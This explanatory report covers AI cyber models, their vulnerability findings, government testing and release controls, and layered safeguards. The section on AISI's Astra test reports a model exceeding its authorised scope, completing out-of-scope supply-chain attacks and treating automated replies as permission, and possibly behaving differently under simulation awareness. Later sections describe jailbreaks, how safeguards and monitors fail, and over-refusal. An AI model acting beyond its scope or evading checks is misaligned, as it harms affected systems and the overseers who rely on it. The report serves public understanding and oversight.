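Press reports disagree about how many of the 81 findings Mozilla had fixed. ITPro's *OpenAI says its new cyber-focused AI model found thousands of Linux kernel* said that Mozilla had patched them, and The Vanguard USA relayed a similar claim from CyberScoop. But The Indian Express reported that Mozilla had begun releasing fixes, and Hardwareluxx reported that it had fixed over 60. Grinstead said the model had "helped us ship fixes to millions of users", which fits either account. Mozilla had probably fixed most of the 81 by early November, but not all.

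### Were the 948 Linux flaws patched?

OpenAI's Linux search began with agents that picked out the security-relevant parts of the kernel that ordinary users can reach, about 7% of the code. Other agents found and reproduced possible flaws there, and then another group tried to exploit the most promising ones on machines running a normal Linux distribution with its protections switched on. The agents then wrote patches. The run cost $1.2 million, or about $1,280 for each of the 948 flaws they exploited.

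All 948 flaws allow local privilege escalation. An attacker who can already run programs as an ordinary user can use one to gain root access, which is full control of the machine. In the invented web-server example, an attacker who had broken into the shop's least important account could then take over the whole server.

The Indian Express reported that 588 of the 948 flaws were previously unknown. The other 360 were already known, but the kernel that OpenAI tested in mid-October evidently still contained them. This shows how long known flaws can remain usable.

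Several headlines claimed that OpenAI had patched all the flaws, including Fadilpašić's (2026) *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel* and The Indian Express' *OpenAI says its AI pipeline found, patched 948 Linux security flaws*. CyberScoop, as relayed by The Vanguard USA, said that all the flaws had been reported to their owners and that patches were in place.

In its 4 November post, *A thousand fewer paths to root*, OpenAI makes the narrower claim that the system "validated and generated patches" for 948 flaws. A generated patch is only a proposal. A researcher must review it, a kernel maintainer must accept it, the makers of each Linux distribution must include it in an update, and administrators must install that update.

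| Stage of the Linux search | Number |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws | 2,308 |
| Flaws that agents reproduced | 1,724 |
| Distinct flaws that agents exploited to gain root access | 948 |
| Critical findings that OpenAI had reported with proposed patches | 304 |
| Exploited flaws with a patch in the main kernel after ten days | 61 |
| Exploited flaws with a patch waiting to join it after ten days | 43 |

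The last two rows come from OpenAI's figures, as reported by Help Net Security, and add up to 11% of the 948. Another 299 flaws were being publicly reported and discussed. OpenAI said it was still working with partners to send the remaining reports, so the claim that all 948 had been patched was wrong when it appeared. The 61 patches may include some that maintainers wrote in response to other people's reports.

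On 8 November, Linux creator Linus Torvalds wrote that fixes were arriving faster than new reports, which "sounds lovely if true", as ITPro reported. His comment suggests that maintainers were making progress on the kernel's overall workload, but it doesn't show how many of OpenAI's findings still needed a patch.

Earlier in the year, OpenAI had reported using GPT-5.5-Cyber in June to produce at least 24 exploits of the same type for Linux. In August, it said GPT-5.6-Cyber had found over 400 privilege-escalation flaws in an unnamed operating-system kernel, three critical flaws in a popular database and at least five flaws in a mobile operating system. OpenAI was still working with partners to disclose and fix these flaws at the time.

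### The ENISA and CERT-EU review

In November, ENISA and CERT-EU, the cybersecurity service for EU institutions, published a review of 27 software projects. They had searched the projects for flaws using several advanced models, including OpenAI models accessed through Daybreak. OpenAI reports that software maintainers assessed 88 of the possible flaws and confirmed 95% of them.

This doesn't mean that only 5% of the models' findings were false alarms. The 88 are the findings that maintainers assessed, and the models may have produced many more. Suppose the models suggested 1,000 flaws, and the reviewers rejected 800 as mistakes and sent the other 200 to maintainers. If the maintainers had assessed 88 so far and confirmed 84, their confirmation rate would be 95%, even though at least 80% of the models' suggestions were wrong. (These numbers are invented, apart from the 88 and the 84.)

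Maintainers may also have answered the clearest reports first, in which case the rate for the remaining reports would be lower. The 95% figure combines all the models, so one model could have been much less accurate than the others. OpenAI presents the result as evidence for combining AI with human expertise, which is a fair reading.

For a maintainer, though, 95% may be the more useful number, because maintainers don't need to care how many mistakes a model makes if someone else removes them before sending a report. Anthropic's 90.6% confirmation rate comes from an earlier stage, when reviewers assessed the model's own high and critical findings. At a still earlier stage, OpenAI's agents reproduced 74.7% of their Linux candidates. Comparing these three percentages would therefore be a poor way to judge which model is more accurate.

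ENISA also used OpenAI's models to identify four flaws in software that EU institutions use, and fixes for all four are now published.

### More good reports than maintainers can handle

In March, Willy Tarreau, a longtime Linux kernel maintainer, said the kernel's security mailing list was receiving five to ten reports a day, up from two or three a week two years earlier. Most of the new reports were sound, according to Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says AI bug reports have made the Linux security mailing*, but researchers using similar tools kept sending duplicates. At the March rate, 948 reports would equal three to six months of the list's traffic, so it makes sense that the kernel community suggested OpenAI send the most serious flaws first.

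Linux developers have changed how they handle reports. Tarreau proposed new wording for the kernel's reporting rules to reduce the number of messages from prolific reporters. The rules also warn that maintainers may abandon a report if its sender doesn't answer promptly or can't discuss the finding. Torvalds asked people who use AI to find flaws to understand them first and to "create a patch too".

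TechSpot (2026) reported that the Linux kernel team was also fixing nearly 2,000 catalogued flaws in each release, up from about 500. Few open-source projects have as many skilled contributors as Linux, so smaller ones may not be able to do the same.

Better reports may not reduce maintainers' work, because maintainers can quickly reject a bad report but have to fix a real flaw. The curl project used to receive many worthless AI-written reports. After it stopped paying for reports, these largely disappeared, and the share of reports that described real flaws rose above its 2024 level. But Help Net Security's *AI is drowning software maintainers in junk security reports* (2026) reported that Stenberg, curl's lead developer, expected the "avalanche" of good reports to make overload worse.

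OpenAI started Patch the Planet in June to take over some of this work. It runs the programme with the security company Trail of Bits, whose engineers help review and fix what the models find. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026) says the programme should reduce the burden on maintainers. Participants include curl and the programming languages Go and Python. Maintainers can ask the engineers to check suspected flaws or improve how the project builds and tests its software, according to Techzine's *OpenAI tackles open-source vulnerabilities with 'Patch the Planet'*.

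Stenberg's participation is encouraging because he has been one of the most prominent critics of AI-driven reporting. The engineers still need the maintainers, who know how a change might break other parts of their software and have to look after the code once the engineers leave.

In *The AI-driven shift in vulnerability discovery* (2026), CNCF, a foundation that hosts open-source cloud projects, asks companies for three kinds of help: paying for computing and AI tools, hiring specialists to sort reports, and letting expert employees spend time on open source. AI developers have been generous with computing and tools. Anthropic offered Glasswing partners up to $100 million in credits, and an OpenAI researcher said the company was devoting significant computing power to finding and patching open-source flaws for free. Without the specialists and employee time, more computing could just add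 to the reports waiting to be handled.

Anthropic's $4 million in donations and its later $35 million open-source fund could pay for people. Anthropic also partnered with Alpha-Omega, a project that helps maintainers process and sort reports. In June, it said it would steadily shift its support from finding flaws to disclosing them, fixing them and getting the patches installed. The Atlantic Council argued for going further and looking at a project's general health, such as whether its maintainers all work for one organisation. It warned that efforts to secure open source purely by finding and reporting flaws would probably fail.

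### What partners report back

Early users also tell developers when a model hinders their work, and developers can use that feedback to train its successor. Security researchers complained that GPT-5.5-Cyber kept refusing legitimate requests, and OpenAI trained GPT-5.6-Cyber to refuse less.

The security company SpecterOps tried GPT-5.6-Cyber early. Its chief technology officer, Jared Atkinson, said the model took less than a day to finish work that earlier models hadn't resolved after weeks of intermittent effort. He also said that fewer refusals helped researchers keep their momentum. OpenAI published his comments in its launch announcement, which was unlikely to include negative ones, so they don't show how typical his experience was.

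Partners also test models in fields where developers lack expertise. Dragos, which specialises in the security of industrial equipment, put one of OpenAI's models on the network of a mock power plant and gave it very little information. The model told the industrial equipment apart from the ordinary computers, then found two zero-days in software that manages the plant's protective relays, which cut the power when something goes wrong. Rob T. Lee, Dragos's chief AI officer, concluded that attackers would need less skill to explore a site and find its flaws, Clubic reported.

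Some partner feedback has led to tools for other defenders. Anthropic worked with its partners on custom instructions for Mythos Preview. In May, it began sharing those instructions on request with qualifying customers, along with software that maps a codebase and sorts the findings. Cisco, also a partner, published a specification that others can use to build a similar system.

OpenAI still wants advice on the later steps, and has asked maintainers, researchers and operators how long to keep flaws private and how to fix old versions of software that no longer receive updates. It has also asked whether governments or operators should exploit a flaw to patch machines that they own or manage but can no longer log in to. This could protect machines that nobody would otherwise update, but it would involve attacking them.

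## Governments as testers, gatekeepers and users

OpenAI and Anthropic write their own rules for who can use their cyber-capable models, but governments also affect who gets access and when. Governments test models, sometimes before release, and in June 2026 the US government decided who could use two of the models. Many government agencies also use them to defend their own networks.

These roles rest on different kinds of authority. A testing body usually depends on an agreement that the developer signed voluntarily, so it can report a problem but can't stop a release. A gatekeeper needs either legal power or enough influence that companies will do what it asks. A government that uses a model is a customer, and the developer can turn it down. In the United States, the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks,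 now has a part in all three roles.

### What official testers receive

The UK's AISI is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (Dunton, *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing*, 2026). AISI describes its work with Anthropic and OpenAI as voluntary. It can get a model before launch and test it with the classifiers switched off.

AISI also tests safeguards. Its staff look for universal jailbreaks, which are general ways around a model's safety rules. DSIT's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* reports the time they needed to find one rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, but they could still get around the safeguards of every system they tested. In July 2026, AISI published early lessons from attacking the monitors that AI companies use to watch their own models.

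The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. It already had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI when it added Google, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. According to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*, companies give CAISI versions of their models with reduced safeguards, and the agreements allow testing in classified environments. By May 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. *Microsoft, Google and xAI will let the government test their AI models* (Gold, 2026) quotes Jessica Ji of Georgetown University, who said CAISI lacked the staff and computing power of the companies it tests.

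A small team can still find flaws that a developer missed. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how CAISI found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. CAISI's experts first thought the flaws were useless to attackers, but then combined them with a technique for hijacking the agent to create an attack that worked about half the time. CAISI had received early access to learn how the product was built, but it attacked the released version, so its work helped secure a product that people were already using and did not delay the launch.

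The NSA joined the testers through an executive order that President Trump signed in June 2026. DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*, reported in August that the agency was taking a key role in the government's voluntary testing programme. ExecutiveGov (2026), in *Tim Kosiba*, explained that the NSA might use a model on its developer's servers, run it in a government-controlled environment, or use it to test the security of classified networks. Kosiba, the NSA's deputy director, would not confirm that any developer had given the agency an unreleased model.

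None of these bodies can veto a release, though a developer may choose to postpone one because of what AISI or CAISI found. But American companies have more reason to worry about a bad result, because CAISI is part of the department that forced Anthropic to withdraw two models in June.

### AISI's test of Astra

AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before its public release to see whether it would stay within its instructions during security work. It published the results on 28 September, almost four weeks after OpenAI rated the model Critical. AISI ran the whole test in a simulation, so Astra could not harm real systems, and switched off the classifiers meant to block this kind of activity.

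A supply-chain attack reaches its victims through software they rely on. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed such an attack on software outside the scope of its task in 29.2% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of its runs, and GPT-5.5 never did. The percentages for Astra and Sol would fit 48 runs per model, with 14 completed attacks by Astra and three by Sol. With that many runs, chance alone would be unlikely to produce so large a difference.

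AISI also rewrote the instructions to make clear that only the listed, local parts of the environment were in scope. Astra still occasionally completed an attack on a simulated internet target, so unclear instructions can't be the whole explanation.

Astra often asked for permission first, which neither older model ever did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had written in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. Asking helps only if a person answers, so a company that leaves a similar model running overnight with automatic replies would lose most of the benefit.

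OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* claims that Astra is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at "staying within its authorized scope". OpenAI's claim and AISI's findings could both be correct. AISI based its test on earlier incidents, so it was looking for a particular kind of failure that might barely affect the results of a broader set of tests. Completing an attack also takes skill, so a more capable model could score worse without being more willing to break the rules. But AISI reported that Astra also engaged in unsanctioned attack activity more often, so greater skill is probably only part of the explanation.

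AISI considers simulation awareness the main limitation of the test. Astra may have noticed signs that it was in a simulation and behaved differently as a result. AISI therefore concluded only that it was "possible" that the model would attempt the same thing outside a simulation. OpenAI's standard safeguards should block such an attempt, but OpenAI has since loosened Astra's safeguards for Daybreak Red customers, although not as far as AISI did. The result is therefore more relevant to approved defenders than to the public.

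AISI had learned about this risk from its own tests. In late July, it gave agents live internet access to download tools, and OpenAI notes that the agents had no explicit instructions about other uses. AISI later found 19 unsanctioned actions on the internet in 122 attempts at two cyber challenges, according to a paper that Willison quotes. It knew of no real-world harm. A government that wants to test a model without safeguards has to build a laboratory that can contain it, and in October AISI said it still had work to do on its own laboratory.

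### The executive order of 2 June

Trump had planned to sign a broader order on 21 May but postponed it, saying he disliked "certain aspects". Mitchell (2026) wrote in *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* that Trump had reportedly heard from David Sacks, his former AI adviser, and others in the technology industry. According to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), by the lobbying firm BGR, the May draft allowed the government up to 90 days with a model before other partners received it, some industry officials wanted 14, and the signed order allows 30. The final version also added the Secretary of Commerce to the officials the responsible agencies must consult.

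The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* gave agencies 60 days to set up a classified process for measuring models' hacking ability, with a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides which models qualify. Agencies had the same deadline to create a voluntary framework under which developers can share those models with the government and choose early partners together with officials.

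Under the order, the 30 days come before the developer releases the model to "other trusted partners". News reports often describe them as a period before public release, which may come much later. If the order had applied to Mythos Preview, a full 30 days added to Glasswing's 63 would have given officials the model 93 days before the public got Fable 5.

The order also required the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian networks, to form a clearinghouse with industry within 30 days. The clearinghouse would coordinate searches for flaws, check the findings and decide which patches to prioritise. It could reduce the duplicate reports that maintainers have complained about, if companies use it.

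Developers don't have to take part in the review. The order expressly does not authorise a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement", but this sentence limits only what officials can do under that section of the order, not their powers under other laws. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) was therefore right to be cautious, calling the order "voluntary in form" and pointing to the substantial machinery it creates.

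### How Fable 5 and Mythos 5 went offline

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June, a week after Trump signed the order, and took both offline within days. O'Brien (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*, reported that Anthropic was complying with a directive that blocked foreign nationals from using them. He wrote that the Commerce Department had "effectively banned" Mythos 5.

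Anthropic could in principle have kept serving American citizens, but it had released Fable 5 to the general public and probably had no quick way to check every user's nationality. The directive was also a problem for Project Glasswing, which had recently admitted organisations from more than 15 countries. Even an American member would have had to deny access to any foreign engineers on its security team.

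The executive order can't have been the legal basis, because it doesn't authorise compulsory approval and officials hadn't finished the voluntary framework. The most likely basis is export-control law, which the Commerce Department administers. Under the department's rules, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as an export, so a ban defined by nationality would fit. This is an inference, because O'Brien's report does not name a statute.

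The government's reasons are also only partly clear. Officials had worried about Anthropic's models since the company announced Mythos Preview in April. Sacks, who by June was co-leading Trump's council of science and technology advisers, said on a podcast that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had told Washington he had created "a cyber weapon called Mythos". Sacks added that there was "some truth" to the concern about its abilities. His comments explain why officials worried about Mythos, but not what they thought was wrong with Fable 5, which had safeguards that blocked most hacking requests.

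Alex Stamos, a security expert at Stanford University, thought the action had no factual basis. He had reviewed an analysis of research on Fable by Amazon, Anthropic's main cloud backer, and found no risks beyond those posed by other public models, including Chinese ones. Stamos is chief product officer at an AI security company, so he isn't disinterested, but his argument deserves an answer. If attackers can get the same help elsewhere, withdrawing Fable protects few people and deprives many others of a useful tool.

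On 26 June, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the company's work on the government's concerns had "yielded significant progress". Fable 5 stayed offline, although Anthropic had presented it as the safer version. Officials could review a short list of defenders but not the general public, so Fable's safety depended entirely on its safeguards. If officials doubted those safeguards, they had a reason to restore Mythos first.

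That same day, OpenAI said it was limiting GPT-5.6 Sol to about 20 customers approved by the administration, but did not name them. The government had requested the restriction. OpenAI could presumably have refused, but the request was hard to distinguish from an order, because OpenAI's main rival had just lost two products and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had discussed the release with Lutnick two days earlier.

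OpenAI also had its own reason to release Sol in phases, acknowledging that the model might pose unforeseen risks in combination with other tools. It said that Sol was better at finding and fixing flaws than at carrying out attacks, and that the model did not cross the company's risk threshold, presumably the Critical one, because OpenAI rated Sol as High. But it objected to the government's part in the arrangement, which it did not want to become "the long-term default". Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress who co-wrote a bill to regulate AI, complained that officials were deciding company by company with "No law. No process. No oversight."

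Neither restriction lasted. GPT-5.6 Sol was generally available by August, and the public regained access to Fable 5. But after this episode, developers could expect a staged release in the United States to depend on the government's consent as well as their own plans, at least when officials chose to intervene.

### The review since August

At the end of July, the framework was nearly ready, but the review process and the definition of a frontier model were still unclear, according to Hess's *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* (2026). On 3 August, CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (2026) reported that the framework was complete. A White House official said that the tests would cover a model's ability to find vulnerabilities and break into outside networks, according to The Yeshiva World's *AI OVERSIGHT* (2026).

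The government had not published the framework by mid-October. The order is therefore the best public guide to the process, which should work roughly as follows:

1. A developer asks the government whether a model under development counts as a covered frontier model.
2. Officials measure its hacking ability with the classified tests. The NSA's director makes the decision after consulting other officials, including the head of CISA.
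3. If the model qualifies, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it.
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together.
5. The developer releases the model to them, and later to anyone else, without needing a licence.

The order does not specify what happens if officials find a serious problem on day 29. The developer could delay the release, add safeguards or go ahead. Under the voluntary framework, the government could only try to persuade the developer, but the June directive showed that officials may have other means. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the result a "de facto" licensing system. That fairly describes how a cautious company would treat it, although the order creates no licence.

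It is also unclear how much testing has taken place under the framework. In late August, Kosiba did not say whether the arrangement was fully running. A few days later, the government was among Astra's first testers, according to *GPT-6 Astra goes critical and OpenAI keeps the key* (2026), a personal blog post. But the government could have done that testing under CAISI's older agreement with OpenAI rather than the framework.

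In August, the White House told leading AI companies that the programme would exclude open-weight models, ExecutiveGov reported. This spares small teams and academic projects a process that they may not have the staff for. But because a developer can't withdraw published weights, the exemption removes the review where a mistake would be hardest to correct. Governments can still test these models after publication. AISI and CAISI jointly tested one, Kimi K3, and found that it trailed the leading American closed models in hacking ability.

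The White House has a separate agreement, also voluntary, with AI companies about their internal controls. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reported that officials met six signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, on 3 December. The companies agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the year to monitor model safety, and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. They also agreed to announce a process for ensuring that models don't access computer systems in unexpected ways, the kind of behaviour AISI saw in Astra.

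### Government agencies as customers

Governments also want these models for their own security teams. The table uses OpenAI's account of how agencies outside the United States have used its models.

| User | Reported use | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| NATO Communications and Information Agency | Protecting NATO's networks | Up to 300 billion tokens a month |
| ENISA, European Union | Searching software that EU institutions use | Four flaws, all with published fixes |
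| CERT Polska, Poland | Searching router software | Six flaws, with fixes that stopped the attacks it had observed |
| ANSSI, France | Access to cyber models | None given |
| Germany's national cyber agency | Access to cyber models | None given |
| Ministry of Digital Transformation, Ukraine | Finding and fixing flaws in civilian infrastructure | None given |

NATO's figure is enormous. Help Net Security reported that when AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra on its hardened Zero Energy network, the median run used 73.1 million tokens. If OpenAI counts tokens the same way AISI does, NATO used enough in its busiest month for about 4,100 such runs. But a token count measures how much work the model did, not whether NATO's networks became safer. The ENISA and CERT Polska results are much smaller but more informative, because they describe particular flaws that now have fixes.

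OpenAI also supported Crossed Swords, a 2026 exercise run by a cyber defence centre associated with NATO. Participants built AI agents for cyber operations and worked alongside them, and Daybreak was part of the technical set-up. Cyber operations can include more than defence, and OpenAI doesn't specify in its account which kinds the agents practised.

Ukraine's case is the most urgent because its essential services face persistent attacks. The risk also differs from the other cases, because Daybreak access helps Ukrainian teams find and fix flaws that a wartime government could exploit in its enemy's systems. OpenAI describes the work as defence of civilian infrastructure, but it would be hard for the company to check from outside that the access is used only for that purpose.

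OpenAI said in April that it was offering its most advanced models to vetted users at all levels of government in the United States. In August, *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use* (Kelley, 2026) reported that the GPT-5.6 models had become available through FedRAMP, the federal programme that authorises cloud services. *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves* (DiMolfetta, 2026) quoted the agency's cybersecurity chief, who expected tasks that took days or weeks to go "much faster". Kosiba said people would still have to check the models' output to make sure the agency complied with the law.

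The June order could eventually help smaller organisations too. It directs CISA to make security tools, including covered frontier models "where appropriate", available to state and local authorities, rural hospitals, community banks and utilities. It covers managed services as well as direct access to the models.

American agencies have had a harder time with Anthropic. According to O'Brien, the Pentagon designated the company a national security risk after it raised ethical and safety concerns about the use of AI in war. Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude, and Anthropic sued. A separate order had just put the NSA in charge of judging models like Mythos 5, one of the strongest of them, when parts of the agency lost access to it in June amid this dispute, as DiMolfetta reported in *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access amid Anthropic supply chain dispute* (2026).

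The government still lacked a single position on Anthropic in September. According to the blog post on Astra, Lutnick said "we trust Anthropic" on 1 September, and two days later a senior Pentagon official still called the company a "supply chain risk". A developer in this situation can satisfy one department and remain unacceptable to another.

### Secret rules and an agency with two jobs

Governments have knowledge developers lack. OpenAI can find out whether a model writes exploits for a hardened browser, but it probably doesn't know which water companies a foreign intelligence service has already broken into. An agency that does know can tell the developer which abilities matter most and which defenders should get the model first. Classified tests are useful for the same reason, since they can include systems the government would never describe to a company. Developers also can't train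 their models on the answers.

Government testing can also help people who will never get access to the model. After the Zero Energy results, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) advised organisations to find and address vulnerabilities "within hours, not days", Infosecurity Magazine reported. The NCSC also told them to treat any cyber-risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as outdated, according to Engadget. This advice is free, and a company that had only an AI developer's announcement to go on might have dismissed the announcement as marketing. But many small organisations won't be able to patch within hours.

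Public accountability is the other main argument for involving the state. Otherwise, companies decide how much risk everyone else should bear, and nobody can vote them out. AISI's Astra report is a good example of what a public body can add, because AISI published an unflattering result about a company whose cooperation it depends on. The American review has produced nothing comparable. On 10 September, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the government had still not released the framework, and Conner wrote the same on 13 October, ten weeks after an official called it final.

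Large AI companies have read the government's AI review framework, which everyone else can't see. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reported that a coalition of groups from the left and right wanted the framework published, and that the government had largely left open-source developers out of the preview. Some secrecy is reasonable, because publishing the test questions would spoil them and publishing the exact threshold might encourage developers to stop just short of it. But the government could keep the tests secret and still explain who makes the decisions, how long they take and how a company can appeal.

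Allies also have reason to worry. The June directive cut off foreign nationals, including those from friendly countries, and Conner asks whether the framework stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. AISI tested Astra before its public release, so allies had not lost all access, but NATO and Ukraine are building some of their defences on services that the US government could interrupt. They can reduce this risk by using models from several developers, provided at least one is not American.

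The NSA is in the most difficult position because its job includes breaking into foreign systems, and a covered model would help it do so. Suppose that, during its 30 days, the agency uses a new model to find a flaw in an operating system that a billion people use. It could send the flaw to the clearinghouse, which would help protect those users, or keep it for spying and hope that nobody else finds it. The order calls for limits on "use" when the government gets access, but it doesn't define them or require the NSA to report what it finds. A published rule that every flaw found during a review goes to the software's maker would remove much of this conflict.

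Britain separates the roles somewhat better, because AISI belongs to a science department. The separation isn't complete, because the NCSC, which helped review the design of Zero Energy, is part of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency.

Several American proposals would replace informal pressure with law. Anthropic has shared a draft bill with members of Congress, and Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) summarises its terms. Under the bill, the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to block a release, and no other agency could suspend a model. The department would have to show a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a cyberattack, a biological weapon or a model escaping its developer's control.

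Under these rules, officials would have had to tell a judge in June what they thought was wrong with Fable 5. That would have answered much of the criticism from Stamos and Trahan. Anthropic benefits from a high threshold, since it lost two products. The threshold would also make it hard to act on a model that helps thousands of criminals commit small thefts, unless the government could add up the losses. And a judge who has to rely on classified NSA tests may find them hard to question.

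Others want the state to have more power. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a proposal by Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, to let the government halt the deployment of AI models that pose catastrophic risks. Trahan was also reworking her own bill to widen the reporting of safety incidents and limit how far federal law could override stricter state laws. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and have promised more oversight, but *United States* (Tam) notes that none of the federal bills on mandatory evaluation or suspension has become law.

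## How safeguards, incidents and pauses shape the next release

The central claim of iterative deployment is that each release helps a developer make the next one safer. Some safeguards do carry over. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) explains that the March model's cyber protections built on those of GPT-5.3-Codex, released a month earlier. But the claim also requires that the lessons come from the releases themselves, and that they make the next model safer even though it is better at hacking.

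Misuse by users and unauthorised actions by the model need separate tests. A filter for harmful requests does little to prevent unauthorised actions, because the request itself may be harmless. OpenAI treated the two as separate paths to severe harm when it prepared Astra, and noted that a model can act without authorisation inside the company before any customer uses it.

### Five layers against misuse

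If a criminal with an ordinary account wants a script that exploits the flaw in the invented web server, the developer has five chances to stop him.

The first safeguard is the model's own refusal, which works wherever the model runs and stops people who ask plainly. It can fail against a jailbreak, such as a long story in which the script is homework for a security course.

Classifiers check the exchange separately from the model, so they may catch a harmful request even if a cover story fools the model. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI added activation classifiers, which examine the model's internal calculations as it works. But a classifier that checks one exchange at a time can miss an attack split over several conversations.

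Cross-conversation monitoring, which OpenAI improved for Astra, can connect those conversations, though less easily if the criminal keeps changing accounts. *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that Anthropic now has Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, its counterpart to OpenAI's Private Safety Processing for customers with zero data retention.

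The developer can also set stricter limits for risky accounts. OpenAI trained Astra to refuse a broader range of requests from users it considers higher risk. This helps against people who have already raised suspicion, but a new or stolen account may have no record of misuse.

Finally, OpenAI has staff available around the clock to investigate newly discovered jailbreaks. It also retests its models against old jailbreaks so that those it has fixed don't start working again. This work can catch what the other safeguards missed, but often only after a criminal has used the gap to get a script.

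OpenAI wrote in its GPT-5.6 system card that its safeguards are meant to make malicious use "at scale" harder while still allowing everyday security work. This goal is realistic, though a single leaked exploit can still do large-scale harm.

### What a 91.5% refusal rate means

OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of disallowed requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The share that got through fell by about four-fifths, from 41% to 8.5%.

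The comparison with Sol probably overstates Astra's improvement somewhat. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains that automated attackers wrote the prompts for its fixed jailbreak tests to defeat earlier models, so Sol was bound to do badly. But half the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used to generate training data, so Astra's improvement can't come only from memorising attacks in its training data.

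An attacker can also try more than once. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, 20 attempts would give an attacker an 83% chance of getting at least one answer. Real attempts aren't independent, since a model that resists one version of a trick will often resist the next. To account for persistence, OpenAI ran a second test that a model passes only if it withstands every attack in a series. Astra did better than earlier models on that test too.

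These tests cover the model alone, without the classifiers that normally surround it, so a real attacker would have to get past those as well as the model's refusals. The failure rate of the whole system matters more but is harder to measure. Anthropic reported that government testers, private firms and its own staff had spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards on Fable 5 without finding a universal jailbreak. This does not rule out narrower jailbreaks, and Anthropic suspects that no developer can currently resist every jailbreak.

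Much of this progress came from people and programs attacking models on purpose. Anthropic has also credited US and UK government testers with materially improving the security of its systems. A developer can learn lessons like these by releasing the model only to testers.

### Legitimate work that gets blocked

Before Astra's launch, OpenAI warned that its safeguards would cause "more friction than we ultimately intend". They might stop legitimate security work and long-running tasks unrelated to security. In ChatGPT or Codex, the user may be able to review a flagged action and continue, but through the API, the task stops. A company that uses the API to have Astra check its software overnight could therefore find the work unfinished in the morning.

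OpenAI also claims that Astra refuses fewer harmless requests than its predecessors. Both statements can be true, because the refusal claim comes from tests of the model alone across many sensitive topics, while much of the friction comes from the additional checks around it. But OpenAI's announcement doesn't give the share of legitimate security requests that Astra blocks, so readers can't tell how much of the rise to 91.5% came from recognising bad requests and how much from refusing more requests overall. The problem is smaller for approved users of GPT-5.6-Cyber, which refuses few advanced requests.

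Anthropic has cited users' complaints about Fable 5's broad safeguards as a sign that the safeguards are strong. The complaints show that the safeguards block many requests, but not whether those are the right requests to block.

A developer can learn more easily from public use where its safeguards are too strict than where they are too loose, because a researcher who can't finish her work will complain but a criminal who gets the script he wanted won't report it. User feedback therefore tends to push developers towards looser safeguards. To find out where safeguards should be tighter, a developer has to attack its own model or closely examine how people use it.

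Many users don't want the developer to look at their sessions. In late October, OpenAI told Daybreak Blue members that it would use data from sessions on personal accounts to improve its models and its protection against misuse, even if they had chosen not to share their data. CyberScoop's *OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Cyber, touting better performance — and safety guardrails* (2026) reported that this angered users who feared OpenAI would train competing products on their work. Fouad Matin, OpenAI's safety lead, then clarified that members could still opt out of training and that the company wanted the data to prevent abuse. OpenAI could learn a great deal about dual-use work from defenders' sessions, but they also contain some of its customers' most sensitive material.

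### Uninvited users of Mythos Preview

A small group gained access to Mythos Preview without Anthropic's permission in April, the month of its release. Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that one member worked for an Anthropic contractor and that the group used this person's access. The group guessed the model's location from details of Anthropic's past practices that hackers had obtained from Mercor, an AI training startup.

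The group had reportedly used the model continuously since its release, though not for cyberattacks, and still had access when Bloomberg published its story. Anthropic said it was investigating. It had found no evidence that the activity had spread beyond its outside vendors or affected its own systems, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Investigates Uninvited Access to Mythos AI Model*.

The group apparently did no harm, but the episode exposed a weakness in restricting a model to trusted organisations. As safeguards against jailbreaks improve, it becomes more attractive to steal access from someone who doesn't need a jailbreak. Glasswing depended heavily on choosing the right partners, but Anthropic's care in choosing them did not address the weak point in this case, which was a contractor.

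### The Hugging Face break-in

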